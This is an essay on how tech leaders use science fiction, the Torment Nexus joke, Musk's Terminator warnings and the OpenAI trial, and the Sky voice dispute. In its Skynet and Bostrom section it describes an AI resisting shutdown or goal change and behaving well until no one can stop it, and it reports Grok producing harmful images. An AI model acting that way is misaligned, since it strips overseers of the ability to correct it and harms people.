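# Technology leaders' use of science fiction and the "Torment Nexus" critique

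## The Torment Nexus joke and the claims it makes

The Torment Nexus is an imaginary invention from a joke about technology companies and science fiction. People now use the name for a real product that a company built despite a warning in a story. Alex Blechman, a game designer and a writer for the satirical newspaper The Onion, posted the joke on Twitter on 8 November 2021. In it, a science fiction author explains that the Torment Nexus was a cautionary tale in one of the author's books. A technology company then announces, "At long last, we have created the Torment Nexus", and credits the novel, *Don't Create the Torment Nexus*.

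The joke's obvious target was Facebook, which had renamed itself Meta on 28 October after the "metaverse", a shared virtual world that its founder Mark Zuckerberg wanted to build. The word comes from Neal Stephenson's 1992 novel *Snow Crash*. Writers soon applied the joke more widely. In GQ, Jack King used it to describe a game show that copied the South Korean drama *Squid Game*, and in *Welcome to The Torment Nexus*, Ingram introduced a newsletter he had named after it.

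The joke also suits artificial intelligence, because leaders of AI companies often explain their work through science fiction. Elon Musk runs Tesla and SpaceX, and he co-founded OpenAI and later started a rival, xAI. He has used science fiction as a warning. Sam Altman, who leads OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has used it as a model for a product. Dario Amodei, who leads Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has used it as a picture of a good outcome.

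Taken seriously, the joke makes four claims:

1. The builders took the thing from a story.
2. The story warned against it.
3. The builders missed or ignored the warning.
4. The harm that the story showed follows.

Any of these four claims can be false while the others are true. A company might borrow an invention from a cheerful book, or borrow from a grim one but understand it and leave out the dangerous part. It might also ignore a warning that was wrong. The joke is funny partly because it combines all four, but anyone who bases an argument on it has to establish each one separately.

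### *Snow Crash* and Meta

Stephenson set *Snow Crash* in a near-future Los Angeles where the US government has shrunk to a remnant and companies run most of what it used to run. The hero, Hiro Protagonist, delivers pizza for the Mafia and lives in a storage unit with a roommate. He uses goggles to enter the Metaverse, a virtual world where he owns a good house. The villain, L. Bob Rife, is a magnate who controls much of the world's communications network. He spreads a virus that is part drug and part computer code because he wants to control minds as well. Hackers catch it by looking at an image inside the Metaverse.

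It is hard to dispute that Meta took the word "metaverse" from Stephenson's novel, along with the general picture of people meeting as animated figures in a virtual place. Facebook at one time asked its product managers to read the novel, according to The Guardian's *The big idea* (2025). But Meta did not get the hardware from the novel. Ivan Sutherland built a head-mounted display in 1968, and the novel doesn't explain how to make a better one.

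It is less clear whether the novel warned against a metaverse. The social theorist Ali Rıza Taşkale (2025), in *How Silicon Valley Billionaires Use Sci-Fi to Rule*, emphasizes the corporations that have replaced governments in the novel. He has also described its virtual world as a consolation prize for a society that has collapsed, and he thinks Stephenson meant readers to be horrified by the contrast between the glamour inside the goggles and the poverty outside them. That is a fair reading of the setting, but the book is also a comedy with sword fights, and its hero has the most fun in the Metaverse.

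In 2022 Stephenson co-founded Lamina1, a company that set out to build the foundations of a metaverse. (Ernest Cline, whose novel *Ready Player One* is about people who lose themselves in a virtual world, announced his own metaverse platform in January 2024.) Someone who starts a metaverse business plainly does not think that a shared virtual world is a Torment Nexus, so the joke is partly wrong about its first target. But Lamina1 pitched an open metaverse that no single company would own, and single ownership is much of what goes wrong in *Snow Crash*. So the business is compatible with a narrower warning about who controls the network. It is also imperfect evidence of what Stephenson meant in 1992, because he started it thirty years later and had a commercial interest in the metaverse.

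Annalee Newitz, an American journalist and science fiction writer, suggested in WNYC Studios' *The Science Fiction Origins of the Metaverse* that Zuckerberg was misreading his own place in the story. If the warning was about ownership, the suggestion has some force, because Rife is the character who most resembles the owner of a worldwide network. But Zuckerberg may instead have seen the warning and not cared, or thought that it did not apply to him. The joke does not distinguish between these possibilities, although they call for different remedies, and better reading would help only if he misread the story.

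Little of the harm in the novel has occurred. Rife's scheme needs a virtual world that the people he wants to infect already visit, and Meta's headsets never attracted a comparable audience. In the same interview, Newitz pointed out that the US government was then trying to hold Facebook to account over suicidal thoughts among young people and the January 2021 attack on the Capitol. Those complaints concerned the company's existing social network, which was not copied from *Snow Crash*. In this example, the borrowing is real and the misreading is plausible, but the warning is narrower than the joke implies and most of the predicted harm is missing.

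### The argument without the joke

Several writers have turned the joke into an argument, though not all make the same one. In November 2023, *We're sorry we created the Torment Nexus* (Werdmuller, 2023) quoted the British novelist Charles Stross regretting his part, as a science fiction writer, in the rise of the Silicon Valley oligarchy. A month later, Stross made his case at length in *Tech Billionaires Need to Stop Trying to Make the Science Fiction*, published in Scientific American. His examples include Musk's plans for Mars, Jeff Bezos's plans for giant orbital habitats, and Peter Thiel's funding of AI, life extension and "seasteading", the founding of settlements at sea. He also cites Zuckerberg, who he says wasted $10 billion on the metaverse. Stross calls the joke a worryingly accurate summary of the situation.

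Stross spends most of his essay tracing the science fiction of the billionaires' youth back to Hugo Gernsback, who founded the magazine *Amazing Stories* in 1926, and to the editor John W. Campbell, whom he describes as racist and sexist. In his account, the genre they shaped combined faith in technical solutions with dreams of getting rich and conquering a frontier. Later authors, he argues, recycled this mixture because they were entertainers giving an audience what it had learned to expect, and readers absorbed its politics. Stross compares this recycling to training a language model (an AI system that learns from large amounts of text) on the output of earlier language models.

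The economist Noah Smith objected to this in Noahpinion's *In defense of science fiction*, where he found hardly any cautionary tales among Stross's examples. He argued that fiction about Mars colonies and orbital habitats tends to be hopeful, as does most fiction about longer lives and virtual worlds. He thought the rich people building AI were trying to produce something like the friendly machines of *Star Trek* and avoid the murderous ones of *The Terminator*, which would mean they had noticed the warnings. The complaint about Gernsback and Campbell is close to the opposite of the joke, because if those editors promoted a bad vision and the billionaires adopted it, the billionaires understood them correctly.

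Smith is right about the structure of the essay. He is less convincing on *Snow Crash*, the item on the list that best fits the joke, where he responds with the general remark that fiction usually portrays virtual reality favourably. He also asks whether rich men get their politics from novels or choose novels that support the politics they already have. Neither he nor Stross can settle this, but Smith leans towards the second explanation because anyone who reads widely in the genre will encounter every political view.

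Newitz's version, published in New Scientist in December 2025, separates the two complaints. The first misreading of science fiction is the Torment Nexus proper, in which people fix on the futuristic technology and ignore the story's point. Newitz's examples are the metaverse and Palantir, the surveillance company co-founded by Thiel and named after the seeing stones in *The Lord of the Rings*. Newitz calls the second the Blueprint Problem, the mistaken belief that a story is an exact model of what comes next and that copying it will bring about a glorious future. This distinction is an improvement because the Blueprint Problem doesn't require the story to be a warning. A reader can make the same mistake with a utopia, and much of what Stross describes fits this description.

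The historian Jill Lepore quotes Blechman's joke in her book *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State*, which came out in August 2026. That month, in Scientific American's *Silicon Valley reads a lot of science fiction*, she argued that technology leaders read a great deal of the genre but read it badly. She borrows her main example from the science fiction writer Ted Chiang. In a well-known thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, someone tells a machine to make paper clips, and it kills everyone because people are in the way. Chiang argued that the modern corporation already pursues one goal without remorse or pity. On this view, the executives who fear a runaway machine don't recognize that the story is about them.

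That accusation is subtler than Blechman's and harder to test, since an executive's public fear of AI would count as evidence for it. It also depends on a particular reading of the robot story. Chiang may be right that corporations behave like the paper clip machine, but that doesn't mean a machine couldn't. Lepore also thinks these men know Robert Heinlein and Isaac Asimov but have never read Octavia Butler, Ursula Le Guin or Chiang. She may well be right, but their tastes are not uniformly libertarian. Musk took the names of his rocket-landing barges from Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, which, as Stross notes in Scientific American, describe a socialist utopia.

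### Whether the writers share the blame

In all these versions the fault lies mainly with readers, except where Stross blames his own profession. The British novelist China Miéville defends the genre outright. According to *China Miéville says we shouldn't blame science fiction for its bad readers*, he thinks science fiction is always about the time when it is written, so anyone who looks to it for plans has already made a mistake.

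Vajra Chandrasekera, a Sri Lankan author of science fiction and fantasy, said in a 2024 interview that he loves the joke but that it "elides culpability in a way". Writers say they were only warning people and never meant their inventions to sound attractive, but he thinks they did, a little. *Snow Crash* supports his view. Stephenson worked hard to make the Metaverse appealing, so a reader who finishes the novel wanting to visit has not misunderstood it. Any author who wants readers to keep turning the pages has to make the dreadful invention interesting, which brings the description close to a product pitch.

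Jo Lindsay Walton, of the University of Sussex, goes further in *The Routledge Handbook of AI and Literature*, suggesting that science fiction may be able to stimulate an invention but not suppress one, just as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of it. If so, a cautionary tale promotes its subject whatever the author intends, and writers who want to prevent a Torment Nexus would do best not to mention it.

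Smith was also replying to Tyler Austin Harper, a scholar of science fiction who held that the genre does little political good but inspires a good deal of harmful technology. One of Smith's readers objected that Harper could not have it both ways, and an influence that works in only one direction does seem suspicious. The same objection applies to Walton, though Walton raises the idea only as a possibility. The evidence is also lopsided. An inventor can talk about the story that inspired a device, but when a story puts someone off building one, nobody writes an article about it. A record of inventions will therefore make warnings look useless even if some of them work.

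### Evidence that fiction shapes what gets built

All of this assumes that fiction affects what companies build. A resemblance between a novel and a product is weak evidence for that. In William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984), for example, corporations dominate a computer network called cyberspace. In a passage that Longreads excerpted from a 2026 essay, Taşkale says that Silicon Valley first built an open internet, quite unlike Gibson's, and only later converged on the corporate version. He concludes that the companies turned Gibson's warning into a product plan. But if the industry started far from the novel and drifted towards it, ordinary commercial pressure could have caused that change without anybody following a book.

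Camilla Hrdy and Daniel Brean, who write on patent law, looked for firmer evidence in a 2025 study. They call the idea that fiction generates inventions the Gernsback hypothesis, because Gernsback, who held dozens of patents, thought that a science fiction story works much like one. A patent gives an inventor exclusive rights to an invention for about twenty years in return for publishing enough detail for a skilled reader to make it. Gernsback argued that a story also discloses an idea, which a later reader may get to work. Hrdy and Brean reason that for this to happen, the story must contain something useful, a later inventor must take it in, and it must influence what that inventor makes.

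They tried several ways of checking. The easiest is to find inventions that appeared in fiction before anyone patented them, and there are plenty, from magnetic railways to smart contact lenses. But a story can describe an invention first without influencing the inventor, as Gernsback's own favourite case shows. In his 1911 story, the hero tracks a Martian's spacecraft with a pulsed, reflected wave, a recognisable description of radar. Robert Watson-Watt, whose patents laid the groundwork for radar, had not heard of the story when he did his work, and was astonished when someone later showed it to him. Gernsback was not the first with the idea either, since the German inventor Christian Hülsmeyer had patented a device for detecting ships with reflected waves several years earlier.

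A citation is better evidence because it at least shows that whoever cited the work knew of it. Patent examiners compare each application with what is already public, including fiction. One examiner initially rejected Charles Hall's waterbed because Heinlein had described a hydraulic bed in *Stranger in a Strange Land*, and Hall had to add technical detail before he got his patent. Such cases are rare, and this one shows only that the examiner knew of Heinlein's bed, not whether Hall did.

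Looser mentions in the body of a patent are more common. Hrdy and Brean's search of Google Patents found Asimov's name 75 times, often in connection with his Three Laws of Robotics, which are meant to keep his fictional robots from harming people. Some inventors discuss the laws seriously, even if only to call them too simple. Other mentions are playful, such as one Google patent's use of Asimov and one of his books as sample data for a search tool.

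The most telling example for the metaverse is a patent that New York University filed in 1997 for software to animate virtual characters. The inventors cite *Snow Crash* and describe its Metaverse as part of their motivation. They add that the novel touches on the importance of good tools for making avatars but does not describe any, and that their own characters, unlike Stephenson's, can act without a person controlling them. The novel gave the engineers a goal and a vocabulary, but they had to work out the rest themselves. Blechman's joke still applies, because it is about a company wanting what was in the book, whether or not the book explained how to make it.

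Counts like these probably understate the influence of fiction. An applicant must disclose earlier work that bears on whether the invention deserves a patent, but doesn't have to say what inspired it. If a journal article has the same content in more detail, the applicant can cite that instead of the novel, even if the novel inspired the invention. Examiners spend only about eighteen hours on an application and have little reason to spend them reading fiction. Until 2000, the US patent office also kept rejected applications secret, so nobody can count the earlier ones that were rejected because a novel had already described the invention.

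Patent mentions can also overstate science fiction's influence, because lawyers write most patents and may add a reference to *Star Trek* to liven up a dull page. Hrdy and Brean concede this, so they seem a little too quick to conclude that the mentions have really only one explanation, that science fiction matters to some inventors. Their more cautious finding seems right, that some inventors took ideas and ambitions from stories but there is no sign that stories supply useful technical information on any broad scale.

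*Consumers' reaction to sci-fi as a source of information for technological development* (Messeni Petruzzelli, Mora and colleagues, 2024) proposes that companies can use viewers' reactions to judge whether there would be a market for something that does not yet exist. The researchers studied *Black Mirror*, a British television series in which most episodes show a technology going wrong. They measured how much people on Twitter engaged with the technology in each episode and how many related patents inventors filed per day. In most cases, Twitter engagement changed significantly after the episode first aired. In a smaller group of cases, the average rate of patent filings also changed.

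A correlation in time cannot show that horror stories about gadgets lead companies to patent them, which would be awkward for anyone who believes in warnings. The writers of *Black Mirror* pick subjects that are already in the news, and the same news may have prompted engineers to start work before the episode existed. A patent also takes months to prepare, so filings soon after a broadcast probably reflect earlier decisions. And with many episodes to test, a few will show a shift by chance. The study supports only a weaker claim than the joke requires, that public interest and inventive activity sometimes move together around a broadcast.

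The best evidence of whether fiction inspired a particular product is usually what its builder has said. Simon Lake, an American submarine pioneer, wrote that Jules Verne was "in a sense the director-general of my life", and that as a boy he had found faults in the submarine of *Twenty Thousand Leagues Under the Sea* and set about improving on it. His 1900 patent describes ballast tanks that work much like Verne's. But people also simplify their own histories. For years, people said that Martin Cooper, who led the invention of the mobile phone, had got the idea from Captain Kirk's communicator in *Star Trek*. In 2015 Cooper said that the story was exaggerated and that he had gone along with it without believing it. He said that if a fictional gadget had inspired him, it was an older one, the wrist radio worn by the comic-strip detective Dick Tracy.

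## Science fiction as a warning: Musk, the Terminator and the demon

Elon Musk was warning about AI on television eighteen months before he helped to found an AI company. In June 2014 the business channel CNBC asked him about his investment in Vicarious, a small AI firm. He said that he had also invested in DeepMind, a British AI company, before Google bought it, and that he wanted to keep an eye on a potentially dangerous field rather than make a return. When an interviewer asked what the danger was, he replied, "There have been movies about this, you know, like 'Terminator'," according to transcript extracts in *Elon Musk interested in AI safety*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong.

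When the interviewer asked Musk which dangers he could do something about, he said, "I don't know." He then pointed out that the people who create the AI in *The Terminator* don't expect it to turn out as it does, and compared this to the Monty Python sketch in which nobody expects the Spanish Inquisition. His point seems to have been that people who build AI can get a result they did not foresee.

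The second remark came in October, at a symposium for the centenary of the aeronautics and astronautics department at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Someone in the audience asked whether Musk planned to enter the field of AI. He didn't answer that, but said that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat" and that he was increasingly inclined to want regulatory oversight, perhaps both national and international. He added, "With artificial intelligence we're summoning the demon," and reminded the audience of the stories in which a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the demon, and it "doesn't work out".

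The image of summoning a demon comes from tales of magic. The engineers in *The Terminator* are taken by surprise, whereas the summoner knows that demons are dangerous and brings holy water, but makes the mistake of trusting his precautions. This makes the story an awkward one for Musk, who later started two AI companies.

Musk's request for regulation got less attention than his comparison of AI to a demon. The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to ‘summoning the demon’* printed his whole answer but did not discuss oversight. It ended with a joke about going into the woods to contact Skynet, the AI in the *Terminator* films.

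### Skynet and the research argument

Skynet is a computer network that the US military trusts to run its defences. In the second Terminator film, from 1991, Skynet goes online, takes over strategic decisions from people, learns at an accelerating rate and becomes self-aware 25 days later. When its operators panic and try to shut it down, it fires nuclear missiles at Russia, because it knows that the Russian counter-attack will destroy its enemies in the US. The survivors spend years fighting its robots, some of which look human.

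By the time he spoke at MIT, Musk also knew a more careful argument. In August 2014 he had recommended Nick Bostrom's new book *Superintelligence* on Twitter, adding that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?* Bostrom argued that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task, would not necessarily have humane aims, since a system could be very good at pursuing almost any goal. He also argued that staying switched on, gathering resources and preventing people from changing its goal would help a machine achieve nearly any goal. A capable system with the wrong goal could therefore treat people as obstacles, like the paper clip machine in his thought experiment, without hating anyone or having a body.

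Musk gave a short version of this himself. In early October, *Elon Musk says your spam filter might kill you* (Geier, 2014) quoted him worrying about a machine that repeatedly improves itself and has a harmful "utility function", a technical term for the measure of success that a system tries to maximise.

The film is closer to Bostrom's argument than its reputation suggests, because Skynet attacks when people try to shut it down. One commenter on LessWrong noted that Skynet and its robots never gloat or do evil for its own sake, and "just try to get the job done". But the film's turning point is Skynet becoming self-aware, which plays no part in Bostrom's argument, and the film gives human fighters a reasonable chance. Bostrom thought a capable system might behave well until nobody could stop it, in which case there would be no obvious moment to try to shut it down.

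People who work on AI risk have often found the comparison a nuisance. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the subject, told Scientific American in *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that when the institute first started talking about AI risk, every article about its work "had a Terminator in it". The LessWrong commenters of 2014 objected that the film suggests a machine that wants to conquer people. Intelligent readers see that a computer has no obvious reason to want this, they argued, and then assume that the worriers have no better argument. One commenter had thought until about six months earlier that anyone who feared harm from AI was "a loony", and changed his mind only after reading about the paper clip machine.

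Other researchers, more concerned with the AI already in use, object that stories about a machine uprising distract people from present harms. The sociologists Vicsek and Pinter (2026) cite this criticism in *Envisioning AI futures*, but their interviews also show why comparing AI to such stories is so convenient. They interviewed 60 students in Budapest, aged 19 to 23, none of whom studied science or technology. Half of the interviews took place in 2021 and 2022 and the rest in 2024 and 2025. Only 15 of the students said they liked science fiction, yet many thought of *The Terminator* first when asked to imagine a very bad future with AI. About a third used a film as shorthand ("Like the Matrix!" said one) and expected the interviewer to fill in the rest.

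The students thought that milder versions of the problems in the films might be real, though they did not usually take the films as forecasts. They found it much harder to describe a good future in any detail. So a speaker with a few seconds on television can name *The Terminator* and be understood. Another LessWrong commenter defended Musk in roughly this way, writing that it is easier to lead people to an idea from "inaccurate but known territory". That seems right as long as the speaker then explains the idea. On CNBC Musk did not go beyond the film, but in October he had a better argument and sometimes used it.

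### Whether killer robots change opinions

People can understand a warning drawn from science fiction without being persuaded by it. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested science fiction's persuasive effect in a survey experiment about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person deciding each time. Campaigners for a ban call these weapons "killer robots", and their opponents accuse the campaigners of exploiting films to frighten the public.

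Young and Carpenter asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular films and series they had seen from a list that included several with killer robots. Half answered before giving their views on the weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and half answered afterwards. They reported on the politics site Good Authority that neither the order of the questions nor calling the weapons "killer robots" made a significant difference across the whole sample. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and being reminded of the films strengthened this opposition, but only among the most devoted viewers.

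The result for devoted viewers is the weakest part of the study. People who watch a lot of science fiction differ from other people in many ways, and an effect in one subgroup may be due to chance. The overall result is more solid but narrower than it sounds, because reading a list of film titles is very limited exposure to science fiction. Most Americans had also absorbed the message of *The Terminator* long before the survey, so the experiment could detect the effect of a reminder, which is about what Musk offered on CNBC, but not the effect of having grown up with the films.

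*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman et al., 2021) reports similar results from a newer experiment, run inside a nationally representative online survey. Participants saw pictures of virtual assistants, personal robots or menacing AIs from films, or no picture at all, and the pictures did not affect opinions about developing, funding or banning AI. However, people who read a text presenting AI as social progress supported it more than people who read one presenting it as Pandora's box. This gap alone doesn't show whether the hopeful text raised support or the gloomy one lowered it. Still, Pandora's box, like the demon, comes from an old story about releasing something that nobody can put back, so the result suggests that the demon may have been a more effective choice than the Terminator.

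Whole stories may have more influence. *It's the end of the world and they know it* (2018) reports three experiments in which dystopian fiction made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. The experiments were not about AI, so they show only that fiction can shift some political attitudes.

### What Musk built

In December 2015 Musk, Altman and several others launched OpenAI as a nonprofit. Musk gave it $38 million over the next few years. More than ten years after the launch, he testified in court that he had backed OpenAI because Google co-founder Larry Page had not taken the dangers of AI seriously and had called him a "speciesist" for preferring humans to digital life. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports his testimony that he and Altman had wanted to keep AI away "from the bad guys".

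Musk's answer to the demon problem is that if someone is going to build a very powerful AI whatever he does, it's better for people who worry about it to get there first, or at least be near the front. He gave a related reason for his brain-implant company, Neuralink. Fortune (2017) quoted him saying that the aspiration was "to avoid AI becoming other", and in court he spoke of a symbiosis between AI and humans.

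The obvious objection to building AI out of worry is that each new company gives the others a reason to hurry, which is bad for safety. Josh Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, raised this with Musk in February 2018, at a staff meeting about Musk's departure. The founders had decided that they needed a for-profit arm to raise enough money, and Musk had wanted control of it, but the others had refused. At the meeting, Musk described his plans to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can match people at most mental work, somewhere else. Achiam testified that Musk seemed to want to build it very fast because he feared that someone else would do the wrong thing with it, and that this struck Achiam as "obviously unsafe and reckless". Musk called him a jackass. Colleagues later gave Achiam a golden trophy of a jackass, which was presented by Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI.

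The story comes from KTVU's *Live updates* on the trial, and Achiam is not a neutral witness, since he holds a stake in OpenAI worth more than $50 million. But events since 2015 partly support his worry. The founders set up OpenAI as a counterweight to Google. Seven OpenAI leaders then left to form Anthropic, and Musk started xAI in 2023, so an attempt to restrain one company added at least three more to the race. Musk could answer that Google would have pressed on anyway, and there is no way to test that claim.

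### The trial

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, in 2024, accusing them of betraying the nonprofit's mission in order to enrich themselves. He was the first witness at the trial in Oakland, California, and on 28 April 2026 he told the jury that AI "could kill us all". The Washington Examiner's *Musk warns against ‘Terminator outcome’ in OpenAI testimony* (2026) reports that he went on, "We want to be in a Gene Roddenberry outcome, like Star Trek." He said he did not want a James Cameron film like *The Terminator*.

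Musk argued that the people building AGI should not need to make financial returns, but acknowledged that his own company, xAI, is a for-profit business. When OpenAI's lawyer asked whether a for-profit AI company creates a safety risk, and whether xAI has that risk too, Musk said yes to both. The lawyer also asked about OpenAI's "safety card", an informal name for the document in which a developer describes a model's limits and safety tests. "Why would it be a card?" Musk replied, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). The argument that someone worried about AI should build it depends on that person taking more care than other developers, and Musk gave the court little evidence that he did.

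On 30 April, before the jury came in, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled that Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher and an expert witness for Musk, could not testify about AI extinction scenarios. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she said, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026). She also found it ironic that Musk, despite these risks, was "creating a company that is in the exact space", as TechRadar's *This is a real risk, we all could die* quotes her. Later that day Musk testified that anyone who makes a lot of robots has to avoid "a Terminator situation", and that in the worst case AI kills everyone. She told him to stop making such statements, saying "It's enough" and that the jurors had got the point, according to SFist.

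The case ended on 18 May without a decision on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, as Musk alleged. After less than two hours, the nine jurors decided unanimously that he had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed his claims, as WMOT's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported. Musk said he would appeal.

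### Musk and the joke

Blechman's joke fits Musk closely in some ways and poorly in others. Musk did not take the idea of AI from *The Terminator*. Researchers had already been working on AI for decades when he used the film to describe its dangers. Of his products, Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, most resembles something from the film, but robot bodies are the part of the film that matters least to Bostrom's argument. The film's warning is mainly about handing weapons to a machine that its owners can't switch off, while Musk used the film to give a broader warning.

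The Torment Nexus joke is about a company that has not understood the book, but Musk understood the warning and repeated it publicly. He then built the technology anyway, for a reason he could state, so better reading would not have stopped him. The reason might even be a good one, if powerful AI was coming regardless and he had been unusually careful with it. But the man with the pentagram could say the same, and Musk's testimony about xAI makes it hard to see how Musk is different.

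No AI has done anything like what Skynet does in *The Terminator*, but that is weak evidence against a warning about systems more powerful than today's. The best-known complaints about Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, involve harms unlike those in the film. They are that Grok has posted racist messages and made sexual images of adults without their consent, as well as explicit images of children.

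## Science fiction as a product model: Altman, "her" and the Sky voice

Sam Altman's favourite film about AI is Spike Jonze's romance *Her* (2013). Theodore Twombly, a lonely man whose marriage is ending, installs an operating system that has a personality and calls itself Samantha. It talks to him through an earpiece in Scarlett Johansson's voice and sees through the camera of a device in his pocket. Samantha clears his backlog of email, helps with his divorce and gets him a book deal, and they fall in love. But she learns far faster than he can. Near the end she admits that she is talking to thousands of other people at the same time and is in love with 641 of them. Then all the operating systems leave for somewhere people can't follow. In the last shot, Theodore sits on a rooftop with a human friend, who rests her head on his shoulder.

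Altman praised *her* on 12 September 2023, when Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, interviewed him at its annual conference. BGR quotes him as saying that the idea of people using an AI by talking to it in ordinary language was "incredibly prophetic" and had "certainly more than a little bit inspired us". He also liked the idea of a personal agent that tries to help, since most films depicted "robots shooting us or something". In Salesforce's edited transcript, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, he adds that Hollywood could use some new tropes. He doesn't discuss the film's love affair or how it ends in either BGR's account or the transcript.

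The journalist Karen Hao thinks *Her* has mattered to OpenAI for much longer. According to a Film Stories essay on what Altman gets wrong about the film, she called him "deeply obsessed" with it and said that throughout the company's history he had held it up as what OpenAI should build. She thinks people at OpenAI use popular culture to make their goal concrete because artificial general intelligence has no agreed definition.

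### The dispute over Sky

OpenAI introduced its GPT-4o model on 13 May 2024. It could reply to speech about as quickly as a person does, respond to what a phone's camera showed and put emotion into its voice, according to TIME's *OpenAI*. In the demonstrations it spoke as "Sky", one of five voices that ChatGPT users could choose. The same day, Altman posted one word on X: "her".

A week later, Johansson accused the company of using a voice that her closest friends could not tell from her own. The two sides agree on most of the events. The dates below come from OpenAI's *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024), except those of the post and Johansson's statement.

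- 10 May 2023: casting directors working for OpenAI advertise for voice actors. More than 400 actors apply in under a week.
- June and July 2023: the five actors whom OpenAI has chosen record their voices in San Francisco.
- 11 September 2023: Altman asks Johansson to become a voice of ChatGPT. She declines a week later.
- 25 September 2023: OpenAI releases the five voices, including Sky.
- 10 May 2024: Altman contacts Johansson's team again and asks whether she might reconsider.
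- 13 May 2024: OpenAI demonstrates GPT-4o, and Altman posts "her".
- 15 May 2024: OpenAI begins talking to Johansson's team about Sky.
- 19 May 2024: OpenAI withdraws Sky.
- 20 May 2024: Johansson publishes her statement, and Altman replies.

Johansson and OpenAI disagree about what Altman offered her. In her statement, which Android Authority reprinted, Johansson wrote that he wanted her to voice "the current ChatGPT 4.0 system" and told her she could "bridge the gap between tech companies and creatives" and that people would find her voice comforting. OpenAI says she would have been a sixth voice alongside the other five.

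OpenAI says it paused Sky out of respect for Johansson's concerns, but she says it agreed reluctantly, after her lawyers had written to the company and to Altman twice. Fortune (2024) reported that she also took Altman's one-word post as a hint that the likeness was deliberate. Altman replied that the voice was not hers and "was never intended to resemble hers", that OpenAI had cast the other actress before approaching Johansson, and that he was sorry "we didn't communicate better".

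### Hiring records and voice comparisons

The Washington Post's *OpenAI didn’t copy Scarlett Johansson’s voice for ChatGPT, records show* (2024) draws on documents, recordings and interviews to confirm Altman's claim about timing. OpenAI hired the Sky actress in June 2023, about three months before Altman first spoke to Johansson. The casting flier asked for non-union actors who sounded between 25 and 45 and had "warm, engaging [and] charismatic" voices. The actress's agent said OpenAI never mentioned Johansson or *Her*. The actress's natural voice sounded identical to Sky in short recordings of her first voice test.

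This is good evidence against the most popular theories at the time, that OpenAI had built Sky from Johansson's recordings or had looked for a substitute after she refused. It doesn't rule out that someone at OpenAI wanted a voice like Samantha's from the start and recognised one among the applicants. Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, said Altman was travelling for much of the casting and the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, made the decisions alone. Murati said she had not known what Johansson sounded like. But both women worked for OpenAI, which also supplied the documents, and the agent spoke anonymously.

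NPR asked a speech laboratory at Arizona State University to measure how similar Sky's voice was to Scarlett Johansson's. The researchers used several AI models built to judge voice similarity to compare Sky's audio from OpenAI's demonstrations with the voices of about 600 professional actresses. Johansson's voice was closer to Sky's than 98% of the others, according to NPR's *Voice analysis shows striking similarity between Scarlett Johansson and ChatGPT* (2024). The models often rated Anne Hathaway's and Keri Russell's voices as even closer. Sky was slightly higher in pitch and more expressive, and Johansson was breathier, but the researchers estimated that their vocal tracts were the same length. Visar Berisha, who led the analysis, called the voices "similar but likely not identical".

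The 98% figure is less damning than it sounds. Two per cent of 600 is 12, so about a dozen actresses in the sample may have sounded at least as much like Sky as Johansson did. A company choosing a warm, charismatic voice from 400 applicants could easily pick one that similar by accident. The figure does show that the likeness some listeners heard was real.

The approaches to Johansson, Altman's post and the likeness between the voices are well established, but an intention to imitate her is not. NPR noted that nobody outside OpenAI knows whether Altman privately told the people casting Sky to use her as a model. His post could have been a boast about the voice, or could have meant what he told Benioff, that the film was right about how people would use AI.

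Still, OpenAI had reason to know about the resemblance well before the demonstration. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) pointed out that a Washington Post article about the voices had already described Sky as "somewhat similar to Scarlett Johansson". Even if the casting was innocent, the company demonstrated GPT-4o with a voice that people had compared to Samantha's, and its chief executive then posted the film's title. Altman seems more likely to have been happy to benefit from the likeness than to have planned it.

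### Sound-alikes and the law

OpenAI's defence that the Sky voice belongs to another actress might not have protected it in court. Many US states recognise a right of publicity, a person's right to control the commercial use of their name, likeness and sometimes voice. Someone can violate this right without copying a recording.

The leading case on voice imitation is *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988). Ford's advertising agency wanted the singer Bette Midler to perform one of her hits in a commercial, but her manager refused. The agency had permission to use the song, and it hired one of Midler's former backing singers and told her to imitate Midler's record as closely as she could. A federal appeals court ruled that Midler could sue. It held that a company that deliberately imitates a famous singer's distinctive voice to sell a product has taken something that isn't its own.

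The same court applied this rule in *Waits v. Frito-Lay* (1992). Tom Waits, a singer with a very rough voice, had said publicly that he did not do commercials. An agency advertising Doritos hired a musician to imitate him, using a new song instead of one of Waits's own. A jury awarded Waits about $2.5 million, and the court upheld most of it, including $2 million in punitive damages. The agency's lawyer had warned it of the legal risk before the commercial was released.

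Both cases depended on deliberate imitation, and Johansson's would have been weaker on that point. Ford's agency hired the other singer after Midler refused, whereas OpenAI hired the Sky actress before approaching Johansson. The actress also seems to have used her ordinary voice, and happening to sound like a film star does not bar someone from working. Mark Humphrey, an intellectual property lawyer, told The Washington Post that a jury would probably have to decide whether people could identify Sky's voice as Johansson's. But he thought that the post and the two approaches counted against OpenAI. He asked why the company would contact her again just before the launch if it had never wanted the voice to sound like hers. OpenAI says it wanted her as an additional voice, which is possible but would have been awkward to explain after the post.

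No court has considered the dispute. Johansson does not appear to have sued, and California's usual two-year limit for such a claim has passed.

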